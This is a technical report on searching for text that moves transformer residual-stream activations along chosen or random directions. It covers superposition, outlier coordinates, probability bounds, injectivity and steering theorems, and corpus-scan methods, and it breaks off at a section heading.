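# Searching for inputs that move transformer residual-stream activations along a chosen direction

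## The residual stream as a vector space, and what a search looks for

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to find out what those numbers represent. One common method is to choose a pattern of activity inside the model and search for text that produces it strongly. If the texts have something in common, such as mentioning bridges, the researcher has a first guess at what the pattern represents. In this report, the patterns are directions in the residual stream, the running vector that a transformer keeps for each piece of its input. Researchers usually pick a direction because they already have some reason to think it means something. A random direction is a harder case, but a useful one, because it shows what the search finds when there is no such reason. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) ran this test in *Fluent Dreaming for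 Language Models* on Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters.

### How the stream adds up

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often fifty thousand or more. It looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Attention carries information from earlier token positions to later ones, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Each part computes a new vector and adds it to the one it started from. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position into a score for every token that might come next.

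So the activation h at layer L and token position t is just a sum:

h(L, t) = embedding of token t + (attention output + MLP output) of layer 1 + … + (attention output + MLP output) of layer L

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum as a communication channel. It does no processing itself, and layers pass information to each other only through it. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones; Pythia-12B has 5,120. These dimensions are few compared with the neurons that write to them. A typical MLP has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer adds its negative, and Elhage and colleagues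 saw hints that some neurons and attention heads remove information this way.

Each layer reads from the stream through linear maps, but layer normalisation is applied first. It subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. Every step except the division is a fixed linear operation plus a constant. A layer therefore receives a linear function of the activation, rescaled by a number that depends on the activation itself, plus a constant. Doubling every entry of the vector leaves the layer's input almost unchanged.

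The addition is exact, but adding a vector v to the stream at layer 10 does not move the activation at layer 20 by v, or by any simple function of v. Every MLP, normalisation and attention step in between now has a different input and gives a different output, and these steps are not linear. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a short technical note, explains this and also points out that any layered network, with or without a residual stream, is "linear" in the sense of being a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, because all the weights but the last can be set to zero. The note accepts that adding vectors to the stream often changes a model's behaviour in sensible ways, but argues that the architecture is not the reason to expect this. Someone searching for an input therefore cannot write down a desired activation and solve backwards for the text.

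### Directions, projections, cosines

A direction is a vector v of length 1 in the same space as the activations. The projection of an activation h onto v, the dot product h · v, is the simplest measure of how far h lies along v. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) use this quantity in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* when they ask which inputs activate a direction.

Suppose a stream has three dimensions, with an activation (2, 1, −1) and a direction (0.6, 0.8, 0). The direction has length 1, since 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The projection is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0 = 2.0. The cosine is the projection divided by the activation's length, √(4 + 1 + 1) ≈ 2.45, which gives 0.82. A cosine of 1 means the activation points exactly along the direction, and 0 means it is perpendicular. Doubling the activation to (4, 2, −2) doubles the projection but does not change the cosine. Because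 normalisation rescales the activation, the cosine arguably matters more, although most searches maximise some version of the projection.

To judge whether a projection of 2.0 is large, we also need its z-score, which compares it with the projections that random prompts produce. If the projections from random prompts had a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a projection of 2.0 would have a z-score of 3. Thompson and colleagues needed this correction because some random directions are much easier to align with than others. They computed the mean and standard deviation for each direction from 1,024 prompts of random tokens.

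### The hypothesis that features are directions

The linear representation hypothesis, not the arithmetic above, gives a direction its meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) contains its best-known statement. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Under this hypothesis, each feature f has its own direction W_f, and an activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present. The features may be very complicated functions of the text, since only the step from features to activation has to be linear.

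There are decent reasons to expect networks to represent features as directions. Networks compute mostly with linear maps, which handle directions easily, and a representation that relies on direction survives normalisation. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reviews these reasons and the counter-evidence. It concludes that the strong claim, that every feature is a clean direction, is "almost certainly false" for transformer language models, but that directions approximate some features well over a useful range.

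The weaker claim, that some features are directions, is hard to falsify. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, complain that a defender can always answer a counterexample by saying that it was not one of the "some". They want every such claim to name its model, layer, feature and dataset. One of their examples shows how much the choice of feature matters. Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a model trained on records of Othello games, using linear probes, which are classifiers that use only a linear function of the activation. Probes for black against white pieces were 62–75% accurate, while probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. Anyone who tested only for black and white would have concluded that the model's representation of the board was not linear.

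A 5,120-dimensional stream can hold at most 5,120 features if their directions are exactly perpendicular. Superposition is the proposal that it holds many more by using directions that are almost perpendicular. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to compress 20 features into 5 dimensions and recover them. When all the features were active most of the time, the network kept the 5 most important and dropped the rest. As the features became sparse, meaning rarely active, it began storing extra ones in directions that were not all perpendicular, because features that are rarely active together rarely interfere. Elhage and colleagues say it is unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

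*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) found that four families of open language models match the predictions of a toy model in which all features share the space and overlap, which suggests that features overlap in real models too. The overlap can be small. When there are far more vectors than dimensions, some pair must have a cosine of at least about 1/√m, where m is the number of dimensions, but for Pythia-12B this minimum is only 0.014. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah suggested that a Claude model may have at least a hundred times more features than the 13 million in a dictionary extracted from it, most of them very rare. His evidence was that the dictionary had entries for some San Francisco neighbourhoods, while the model could answer questions about individual coffee shops and street intersections.

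Superposition makes a high projection score ambiguous. If an activation is a sum of feature directions, its projection on v is the sum of each feature's strength times the overlap between that feature's direction and v. A high score can therefore come from one feature that lies close to v or from many unrelated features that each overlap with v a little. This is true even when v is a feature's own direction. The toy-model paper measures this interference by adding up the squared overlaps of all the other features with that direction. When the total reaches 1, the other features can together activate the direction as strongly as its own feature does. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes a related distinction between linear representation, where features are stored as directions, and linear accessibility, which concerns how precisely the next layer can recover them.

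One tool for undoing the mixture is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. It computes a list of strengths, ReLU(E h), where E is a learned matrix and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, then multiplies them by a second matrix D, whose columns are the dictionary directions. Training penalises the difference between h and its reconstruction, and also the number of strengths above zero, so that each activation uses few columns. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) motivates the method by noting that single neurons are often polysemantic, responding to several unrelated kinds of input. Because SAE directions are learned from data, random directions are a natural comparison for them.

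### Coordinates with no obvious claim to be special

In theory, none of the 5,120 individual coordinates should be more meaningful than a random direction. If we rotate the whole stream and apply the matching rotation to every matrix that takes input from it or adds output to it, the model computes the same function with completely different coordinates. Standard layer normalisation breaks this symmetry slightly.

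Trained models break this expectation because some coordinates have much larger values than the rest. Tim Dettmers had reported coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 stream dimensions, where a typical layer had between 20 and 60 outlier coordinates. As a more general test, they measured kurtosis, which describes how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If features point in arbitrary directions, the entries of an activation should look like draws from a normal distribution, whose kurtosis is 3. The measured values were far higher, but fell almost exactly to 3 after a random rotation of the same activations.

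Replacing layer normalisation with a version that treats all coordinates alike did not remove the outliers. Rotating a finished model barely changed its loss, so rounding errors in the forward pass were not the explanation either. The strongest evidence came from training new models with a random rotation inserted between the stream and the layers. These models learned as well as the original, and their stream's kurtosis was about 3. When all layers shared a single rotation, the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers computed. The remaining candidate was Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each parameter separately and so depends on the choice of coordinates.

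Elhage and colleagues did not reach a firm conclusion. Caples and Neuhaus supplied the missing comparison in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, which has no preferred coordinates. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed around 0 without it. The model is very small and was trained on children's stories, but the comparison is strong evidence that Adam causes the privileged basis.

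These outliers affect searches along random directions. A random direction in 5,120 dimensions typically puts a weight of about 0.014 on each coordinate, so a coordinate with values 20 times larger than the others contributes about 20 times as much to the projection. Unless the searcher corrects for this, supposedly independent random directions will partly measure the same few outliers.

There may also be special directions that have nothing to do with coordinates. Guda (2026) described the stream relative to the unembedding direction of the token the model predicts, and found that this direction lies at roughly 84–87° to the axes along which activations vary most. The angle alone is weak evidence, since unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The interventions are more persuasive. Continually scrambling the few highest-variance directions, excluding the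 predicted token's own direction, changed the model's text at about the first new token on average, while scrambling a random 12-dimensional subspace took about 23 tokens to have an effect. Directions in a trained network are evidently not all interchangeable, even if the symmetry argument holds for an untrained one.

### Features that need more than one dimension

Some features may not fit on a line, which is the main qualification to the linear picture. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can split it into statistically independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A feature combining latitude and longitude would be reducible because the two are roughly independent. They clustered SAE directions in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and found days of the week and months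 of the year arranged in circles, in calendar order. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that these models use the circles for addition that wraps around the week or the year.

Olah answered that the hypothesis had combined two ideas, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly, and that only the second matters. A circular feature can still behave linearly if features combine by addition and a stronger feature has a longer vector. Each point on the circle then defines a direction with a fixed meaning. The points between the days may or may not mean anything, and he suggested testing this by checking whether midnight on Tuesday lands between Tuesday and Wednesday.

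Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) ran a similar test in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Naming a clock time shifted the weekday activation towards the neighbouring day by at most 6.3°, while adjacent days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as much. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday, the activations formed seven clusters with empty arcs between them, so the best-known multidimensional feature now looks more like seven directions in the same plane.

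A circular feature still complicates a search along one direction. Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle centred on zero. A direction pointing at Tuesday has a cosine of 1 with Tuesday and 0.62 with both Monday and Wednesday, so the top examples will be Tuesdays, with Mondays and Wednesdays scoring lower. A direction pointing midway between Tuesday and Wednesday has a cosine of 0.90 with each. Its top examples would look like evidence for a "Tuesday or Wednesday" feature, which the model may not have.

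### The search problem

A search fixes a layer, a token position, a direction v and a score, and looks for the prompt with the highest score. Researchers can adjust an image's pixels a little at a time, but tokens are discrete, so they can't change a prompt gradually in the same way. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000 to the power 12, or about 2 × 10^56, possible 12-token prompts (the length used in the Pythia-12B work). No method tries them all, so every reported maximum is the best prompt found so far, and a better search could beat it. In many searches the prompt should also be readable, so Thompson and colleagues subtract a penalty proportional to its cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability that a language model assigns to its tokens.

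The choice of layer, token position and sign matters as much as the search method. Activations at layers 4 and 24 are different vectors, and a direction need not mean the same thing at both. Among a few Pythia-12B neurons that Thompson and colleagues examined, one in an early layer depended on tokens near the end of the prompt, while ones in later layers also responded to earlier context. Position matters because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the whole prompt can affect the activation at the last token, but only the first three tokens can affect it at the third. A search that accepts the best score at any position may reward a single odd word regardless of the surrounding text. Sign matters because searching along v and searching along −v are separate problems with different best inputs.

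Centring (subtracting the average activation before scoring) is easier to overlook. The example below scores the earlier activation and a second one on the same direction, (0.6, 0.8, 0). It assumes that the third coordinate is an outlier, so the average activation is (0, 0, 10).

| Activation | Projection | Cosine | Cosine after centring |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, −1) | 2.0 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| (3, 4, 12) | 5.0 | 0.38 | 0.93 |

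The second activation scores higher by projection and by centred cosine, but the first scores higher by plain cosine. Centring can never reorder projections, because it subtracts the same amount from each. The z-score cannot reorder prompts for a single direction either, but it makes scores comparable across directions.

Thompson and colleagues centre the activation and divide it by its standard deviation before taking the dot product. If the division is done coordinate by coordinate, it reduces the effect of outliers, but it also changes which direction the search follows in the original space. For example, if three coordinates have standard deviations of 10, 1 and 1, a search along (0.6, 0.8, 0) becomes a search along roughly (0.07, 1.00, 0). Two studies can therefore both report results for "random directions" when their searches used quite different kinds of direction.

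### Three separate questions

After a search has produced its prompts, one might ask whether inputs can move the activation unusually far along the direction, and whether the inputs that do so share a meaning. One might also ask whether the model uses the direction, so that changing the activation along it changes the output in a corresponding way.

The first depends on which activations text can produce and on how good the search is. The second requires someone to judge the texts, and people easily see themes in short lists. Only an intervention can settle the third. Lee and colleagues similarly distinguish forming a representation (the path from input to activation) from using it (the path from activation to output). High-scoring prompts are evidence only about how a representation forms.

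The weekday experiments show that inputs can move an activation along a direction that has little effect on the model's output. Later clock times move the activation slightly along the ring towards the next day. But when Gupta and colleagues pushed the activation along the ring themselves, the model's predicted hour hardly changed, while an equal push along the off-ring part of the time-of-day shift changed it by one to two hours. Conversely, ordinary text produces no activations in the arcs between the days, but steering an early-layer activation through them changes the output faster than anywhere else on the ring.

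## How far inputs can push an activation: geometry and probability

Geometry partly determines how far text can move an activation along a direction, and some of this can be worked out without running a model. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given activation, so a search for text that moves the activation along that direction starts from a cosine similarity close to zero.

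### Random directions are almost perpendicular

The cosine between a fixed activation and a random direction stays the same if we rotate both, so we can assume the activation points along the first coordinate axis. The cosine is then the first entry of the random direction, written as a unit vector. The squares of the vector's d entries add up to 1 and all entries have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Each entry is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the cosine has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d. For Pythia-12B, where d = 5,120, the standard deviation is about 0.014, and a cosine one standard deviation above zero corresponds to an angle of 89.2°. The distribution is close to normal when d is large, so a cosine of 0.1 would be more than seven standard deviations from zero.

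This is also why superposition has room for so many directions. The chance that two random directions in 5,120 dimensions have a cosine beyond ±0.1 is a little under one in a trillion. A million random directions form about 500 billion pairs, so on average fewer than one pair would overlap that much.

The calculation holds for any activation, provided the direction is random. A search instead fixes the direction and varies the prompt, and a trained model's activations do not fill the space evenly. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for the vectors that layers add to the stream of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 4,096 dimensions. Cosines between random vectors with that many dimensions have a standard deviation of 1/64, or 0.016. When they paired outputs drawn independently from two layers' actual outputs, the standard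 deviation was about 0.033, the same as for random vectors in a space of only about 900 dimensions.

Whole activations can be much closer together than that. *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2023) reports unexpectedly high cosines between hidden states in transformers trained on language and on other kinds of data. A large shared component is enough to cause this. Suppose every activation is the sum of a shared mean vector of length 10 and a prompt-specific part of length 5, perpendicular to the mean. If two prompts have specific parts that are perpendicular to each other, their activations still have a cosine of 100/125 = 0.8. The plain cosine of such an activation with a direction v mostly reflects the mean, which no prompt can change.

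### Some directions are easier to move along

Centring removes the mean but not the differences in spread between directions. Let x be a centred activation and Σ the covariance matrix, whose (i, j) entry is the average of x_i x_j over prompts. The projection is v'x, where v' is v written as a row. Its square, v'x x'v, averages to v'Σv over prompts, so the standard deviation of the projection is √(v'Σv).

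Suppose a three-dimensional activation has uncorrelated coordinates with standard deviations of 10, 1 and 1. Its projection onto the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) has variance 0.36 × 100 + 0.64 × 1 = 36.6, so the standard deviation is about 6.05. Along (0, 0.6, 0.8), the standard deviation is 1. A projection 6 above the mean is therefore about one standard deviation out along the first direction and six along the second.

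A random direction in thousands of dimensions mixes all the axes, which evens out most of these differences unless a few axes dominate. If one axis carries half of the total variance, a random direction perpendicular to it gets only the other half, so its variance is 0.5 times the average. A direction that puts twice the typical weight on the axis gets four times the usual contribution from it, so its variance is 0.5 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.5 times the average. The standard deviations differ by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. One dominant axis would be enough to make some random directions noticeably easier than others, as Thompson and colleagues found in Pythia-12B.

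*Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge et al., 2025) measures how unevenly activations vary, using the standard deviation along each principal axis of 10 million activations from each of several places in a model. It summarizes the results with effective rank, which equals the number of dimensions when all the standard deviations are equal and falls as a few grow much larger than the rest. Effective rank was about 90% of the maximum for residual streams and about 60% for attention outputs. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, every axis of the residual stream had at least 1% of the largest standard deviation. Recovering 99% of the performance lost by removing the activation completely required 96.9% of the axes. So text can move the residual stream along every direction to some extent, and the axes with less variation also carry information.

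I don't think that finding conflicts with *Learning reshapes power-law anisotropy in internal representations* (2026), which describes a common pattern in networks, including large language models, where a few directions hold a large fraction of the variance and many others still carry information. Effective rank depends on standard deviations and doesn't show how much a single axis dominates.

 

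For example, if one of 4,096 axes has 30 times the standard deviation of the others, it holds 18% of the variance, yet the effective rank is still 98%. Wang and colleagues also excluded activations whose length was more than five standard deviations from the mean. This is sensible for estimating typical spread, but the excluded activations may be the ones a search is meant to find.

A single text could still be limited to a small part of the space. *Each Llama3-8b text uses a different "random" subspace of the activation space* (tailcalled, 2024) reports an informal experiment that restricted every layer's output to the main axes of one text's activations, to find the fewest axes with which the model still predicted that text as well as before. One short passage about the meaning of life needed 1,886 of the 4,096 axes. The overlaps between four texts' subspaces were within about 1% of what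 random subspaces of the same sizes would give, and about half of 1,291 generated texts used even the least-used dimension. The author calls this "kind of a null result", and the experiment combines all the layers, but it gives no sign of regions reserved for particular topics. A random direction would have about 68% of its length (the square root of 1,886/4,096) inside the subspace of the meaning-of-life passage.

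### What luck alone can reach

Suppose the z-scores of random prompts are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. If each draw has probability p(z) of exceeding z, then on average n × p(z) of n draws exceed it. The largest of n draws therefore lies near the z at which n × p(z) = 1, and its expected value is slightly higher. The expected maximum is about 3.2 for 1,024 draws and about 5.7 for 100 million. The maximum grows very slowly, roughly like √(2 ln n).

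| Z-score | Random prompts needed for one expected success |
|---|---|
| 3 | 740 |
| 4 | 32,000 |
| 5 | 3.5 million |
| 6 | 1 billion |
| 7.5 | 3 × 10^13 |
| 10 | 1.3 × 10^23 |

With 12 tokens per prompt, 3 × 10^13 prompts come to nearly 4 × 10^14 tokens. Running them through a 12-billion-parameter model would take about 10^25 arithmetic operations, as much as training a large language model. Many high-scoring prompts would exist, but they would be hard to find by random sampling. Of the 2 × 10^56 possible 12-token prompts, more than 10^42 would score above 7.5, and the best would score about 16. These waiting times are for random draws, so they don't apply to a method that uses gradients to choose its next prompt.

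Real activations violate both assumptions. A corpus contains near-duplicate passages, and neighbouring tokens share most of their context, so 100 million token positions amount to fewer than 100 million independent draws. This matters little, because even with a tenth as many independent draws, the expected maximum drops only from 5.7 to 5.3.

Departures from the normal distribution matter far more. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 contains a feature that raises the projection by 10 standard deviations. A sample of 1,024 prompts would miss it about 90% of the time, while a sample of 100,000 would almost certainly include it. If the projection were normally distributed, an increase that large would occur about once in 10^23 prompts. A score of 10 from a corpus scan is therefore strong evidence that the projection has a heavy tail, but weak evidence that the search method is good.

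Thompson and colleagues used random tokens as their baseline, but ordinary prose may have a different mean and spread along the same direction. A passage could therefore score 4 on their scale and still be typical of English text.

### Combining features to reach a random direction

If a model stores features in superposition, choosing features that align with a random direction v may be a faster way to move an activation along v than sampling prompts at random. Suppose a model has 131,072 nearly orthogonal feature directions in 5,120 dimensions, and a prompt can activate any 64 of them at equal strength. The activation moves furthest along v when the prompt activates the 64 features that align most closely with v.

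Each feature's overlap with v is a random number with a standard deviation of 0.014. Choosing 64 out of 131,072 means taking the top 1 in 2,048. In a normal distribution, this top slice begins at 3.30 standard deviations and averages 3.56, so the chosen features have an average overlap of 3.56 × 0.014 = 0.050. Adding them gives a projection of 64 × 0.050 = 3.2. The sum of 64 perpendicular unit vectors has length √64 = 8, so

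cosine ≈ 3.2 / 8 = 0.40

This estimate is slightly too high because the chosen features all lean towards v and so also lean towards each other, with an average cosine of 0.050², or 0.0025. That raises the squared length of the sum from 64 to 64 + 64 × 63 × 0.0025 ≈ 74 and lowers the cosine to 0.37.

The best single feature would reach only about 0.06, and 64 features chosen at random would typically reach 0.014. Someone reading the prompt that reaches 0.37 would find 64 unrelated properties, none of which explains the score on its own.

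Real text can't combine features this freely. A prompt that activates a feature for French legal writing will also activate features for French and for formal language, whatever their overlap with v. Some features exclude each other, and their strengths are rarely equal. There are also too few short prompts to produce every combination. There are about 10^238 ways to choose 64 features from 131,072, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows only about 2 × 10^56 prompts of 12 tokens. Prompts would need to be at least 51 tokens long to outnumber the feature combinations.

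The number of possible prompts also limits the cosine an activation can reach with a random direction. For any fixed activation, the chance that a random direction has a cosine of t or more with it is at most e^(−dt²/2), so the chance that any of N prompts reaches t is at most N times that. For the N = 2 × 10^56 possible 12-token prompts, with d = 5,120 and t = 0.23, this is below 1%. So for over 99% of random directions, no 12-token prompt reaches a cosine of 0.23, whatever the model has learned. The same bound holds after centring. It requires a direction drawn independently of the model, so a learned feature direction can have a much higher cosine with some prompts. It also limits only the cosine, so a prompt can still increase the projection by making the activation longer.

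Later layers may also undo part of a push. Patrawala and colleagues found that in five of seven model families, the vector a layer adds tends to oppose the one the previous layer added, with an average cosine of about −0.2 in Llama 3.1 8B and similar models. The effect depends on the input, since strengthening one layer's contribution made the next layer's correction stronger. It also depends on the direction, since the next layer almost completely cancelled changes in some subspaces and reinforced changes in a smaller one. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and later layers remove the inappropriate ones. GPT-2 and the Phi models did not show the pattern. The study did not include Pythia, so the pattern's importance for the Pythia-12B searches is unknown.

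### Which activations can text produce exactly?

If the searcher could feed the model arbitrary vectors instead of tokens, every activation would be reachable. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove this for transformers that normalise the input to each layer's parts, as most modern ones do. Each part turns x into x + f(LN(x)), where LN is the normalisation and f is the attention or MLP computation. To reach a target y, we need an x that satisfies x = y − f(LN(x)). Normalised vectors have bounded length, so f(LN(x)) does too. The right-hand side therefore maps a large enough ball into itself, and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some x in the ball satisfies the equation. Repeating the argument from the last layer back to the first covers the whole network.

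The proof shows that a suitable input exists without giving a way to find it. It also doesn't apply to ordinary prompts, as Jiang and Haghtalab point out, because each token's input vector comes from a fixed list. Even with no limit on length, there are only countably many prompts. A countable set of points has zero volume in a continuous space, so almost none of the possible activations can be produced exactly by a prompt.

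Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that distinct prompts produce different activations at the last token with probability 1. They fix two prompts and treat the squared distance between their final activations as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume. They rule out the first case by constructing, for every kind of pair, a parameter setting that gives the two prompts different activations. A random initialisation therefore has probability zero of making the two activations equal. This remains true after gradient descent, because a training step can't map a region of parameter space with positive volume to one with zero volume.

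The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and context length, smooth activation functions such as GELU, an initial distribution with a density, finitely many gradient steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, and exact real-number arithmetic. Someone can deliberately make its conclusion fail, for instance by giving two tokens identical embeddings.

Nikolaou and colleagues tested this on real models by comparing the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions. The smallest distance between two activations in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.620 in the last, far above their collision threshold of 10^-6. They then took the 10 prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

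They also turned the result into an inversion algorithm, SIPIT. It takes the activations at every position in one layer, tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the observed activation, fixes that token and moves to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it exactly recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts in an average of 28 seconds, compared with 3,890 seconds when trying tokens in random order. SIPIT's task is easier than the search problem here because it starts from activations that a prompt is known to have produced, and it has one for every position.

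Rounding weakens the guarantee, though perhaps less than expected. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem to every layer and reports no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with 8-bit activations, but a few with 4-bit activations, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none with 4-bit weights. The results probably differ because rounding weights produces a slightly different model, while rounding activations can directly merge two nearby points.

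### Why steered activations have no prompt

Steering adds a vector to the residual stream while the model is running. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that the resulting activation almost surely matches no prompt's activation. If a random vector is added once, it must equal h' − h exactly to turn activation h into another prompt's activation h'. There are only countably many such differences, so a vector drawn from a continuous distribution has probability zero of equaling one.

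Researchers usually compute steering vectors from the model itself, as the difference between its average activations on two sets of prompts, so these vectors are not random in this sense. Mishra and colleagues handle this case by reusing the argument about real-analytic functions. Both the activations and the steering vector are analytic functions of the parameters, so it is enough to find one parameter setting without a match. Their construction assumes at least two prompts in each set, some variation in length, and no position at which every prompt in a set has the same token. The last condition looks too strong as written, because prompts to chat models usually start with the same markers. Violating it doesn't create a match, but the proof as given doesn't cover that case. Mishra and colleagues also show that if a vector is chosen to produce a match at one position, the activations almost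 surely differ at the next.

Mishra and colleagues tested three chat models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, using 10 prompts for each of two steering vectors. SIPIT recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When they forced it to accept the nearest token each time, it usually returned the original prompt, so the steered activations were still closer to that prompt than to the alternatives SIPIT tried. SIPIT only considers prompts of the same length, so they also tried adding up to 64 worked examples before the request. The activations moved further from the steered ones as they added more examples. They acknowledge that their search was not exhaustive.

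The theorem does not account for rounding, but counting the possible states suggests that its conclusion still holds. A stream with 5,120 entries of 16 bits each has about 10^24,660 possible states, and twelve-token prompts can produce at most 2 × 10^56 of them. Mishra and colleagues also got similar results from a model quantised to 4 bits.

### A large projection does not need an exact match

Prompts can produce many activations with a high projection on v even though they miss almost every individual point in the space. Matching a point exactly requires getting all 5,120 coordinates right, but a high projection only requires one number to be large. Similarly, a random real number between 0 and 100 is almost surely not an integer, but many integers in that range are larger than 7.5.

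The theorem also applies to changes far too small to matter. Adding a random vector of length 10^-9 moves the activation to a point that no prompt reaches. If steering moves an activation by eight standard deviations along v, another prompt's activation might have the same projection onto v as the steered one and differ in every other respect. SIPIT would reject that prompt as a match, but a search along v would count it as a complete success.

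How close prompts can come to a steered activation matters more in practice, but Mishra and colleagues leave this question open. For random directions, the counting argument partly answers it. If an activation is perpendicular to v, adding v at 58% of the activation's length brings it to an angle of 60° to v (a cosine of 0.5). For almost every random v, all 12-token prompts stay at least 76° from v, so steering this strong puts the activation at least 16° from any that a 12-token prompt can produce. For weaker steering, the argument does not rule out a close match.

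## Searching without optimisation: random prompts and corpus scans

The simplest way to find inputs that move an activation along a direction is to run the model on many texts, either random strings of tokens or passages from an existing corpus, and keep the ones that score highest. The search doesn't use earlier results to choose the next text, so the outcome depends on the kind and amount of text the researcher uses.

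### Random prompts

To search with random prompts, a researcher fixes a prompt length, draws each token uniformly from the vocabulary, runs the model up to the chosen layer and records the projection of the activation at the chosen position onto the direction. The activations don't depend on the direction, so the researcher can reuse them for any number of directions.

Random sampling is a weak search. If scores were normally distributed, the best of the 1,024 random prompts that Thompson and colleagues used would be only about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. The prompts are more useful for estimating the mean and standard deviation needed to compute z-scores, and 1,024 are enough for this. With that many, the estimated mean is typically off by 0.03 standard deviations and the estimated standard deviation by about 2%, so a true z-score of 7.5 would usually come out between 7.3 and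 7.7. Heavy tails would make the error larger.

Uniformly random tokens are a strange baseline, though, because they look nothing like text. About one English word in twenty is "the", but a uniform draw from a vocabulary of 50,000 picks any given token about once in 50,000 tries. Cross-entropy measures this difference. For a uniformly drawn token, it is the average of −ln p_i over the vocabulary, where p_i is the probability the model assigns to token i. This average is smallest when all the probabilities are equal, so it can't fall below ln 50,000, or about 10.8. Thompson and colleagues found that 12-token slices of the Pile, a large public collection of text, had a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 1.1, so random prompts are more than six standard deviations above the mean for these slices.

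Models also seem to differ more from one another when processing random tokens than when processing real text. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how different models distribute attention over the tokens of the same document. Among models in the Pythia group, agreement was 0.83 on real text (1 is perfect), 0.72 after shuffling the words and 0.60 on random tokens. The last figure is provisional because the texts in the three conditions differed in length.

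To judge whether a passage's projection onto the chosen direction is unusual, a researcher needs the mean and standard deviation of projections over ordinary text, which a corpus scan can compute as it runs.

### How a corpus scan works

A corpus scan starts by cutting existing text into windows of a fixed number of tokens. The model processes a batch of windows up to the chosen layer, which gives one activation per token position. Let H be the matrix with one activation in each row, and V the matrix with one direction in each column. The product HV contains the projection of every activation onto every direction. For each direction, the program keeps a list of the k highest-scoring windows so far and the position of the highest-scoring token in each. A new window that scores higher than the lowest entry replaces it. The program then discards the activations and moves on to the next batch.

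Scoring extra directions takes very little computation. In a stream with 5,120 dimensions, one projection takes about 10,000 arithmetic operations, while running a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 54 billion per token. Scoring would need about five million directions to take as much computation as running the model.

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) used this to build separate lists for the most positive and most negative values of each of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A direction in the residual stream also needs a list for each sign, so the program keeps the lowest scores as well as the highest.

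The choice of which top-activating texts to list limits what a scan can find. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) ran OLMo-7B, an open model, on about 20 million tokens. Each neuron in this model multiplies two numbers, so *GLUScope* kept a separate list of the top 16 texts for each of the four combinations of signs. For one neuron in the last layer, the top texts were clearly related to the word "again" in only one combination, which accounted for 17% of the neuron's activations. Keeping only the texts with the largest positive and negative activations would have missed this pattern.

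### Windows, duplicates and the choice of corpus

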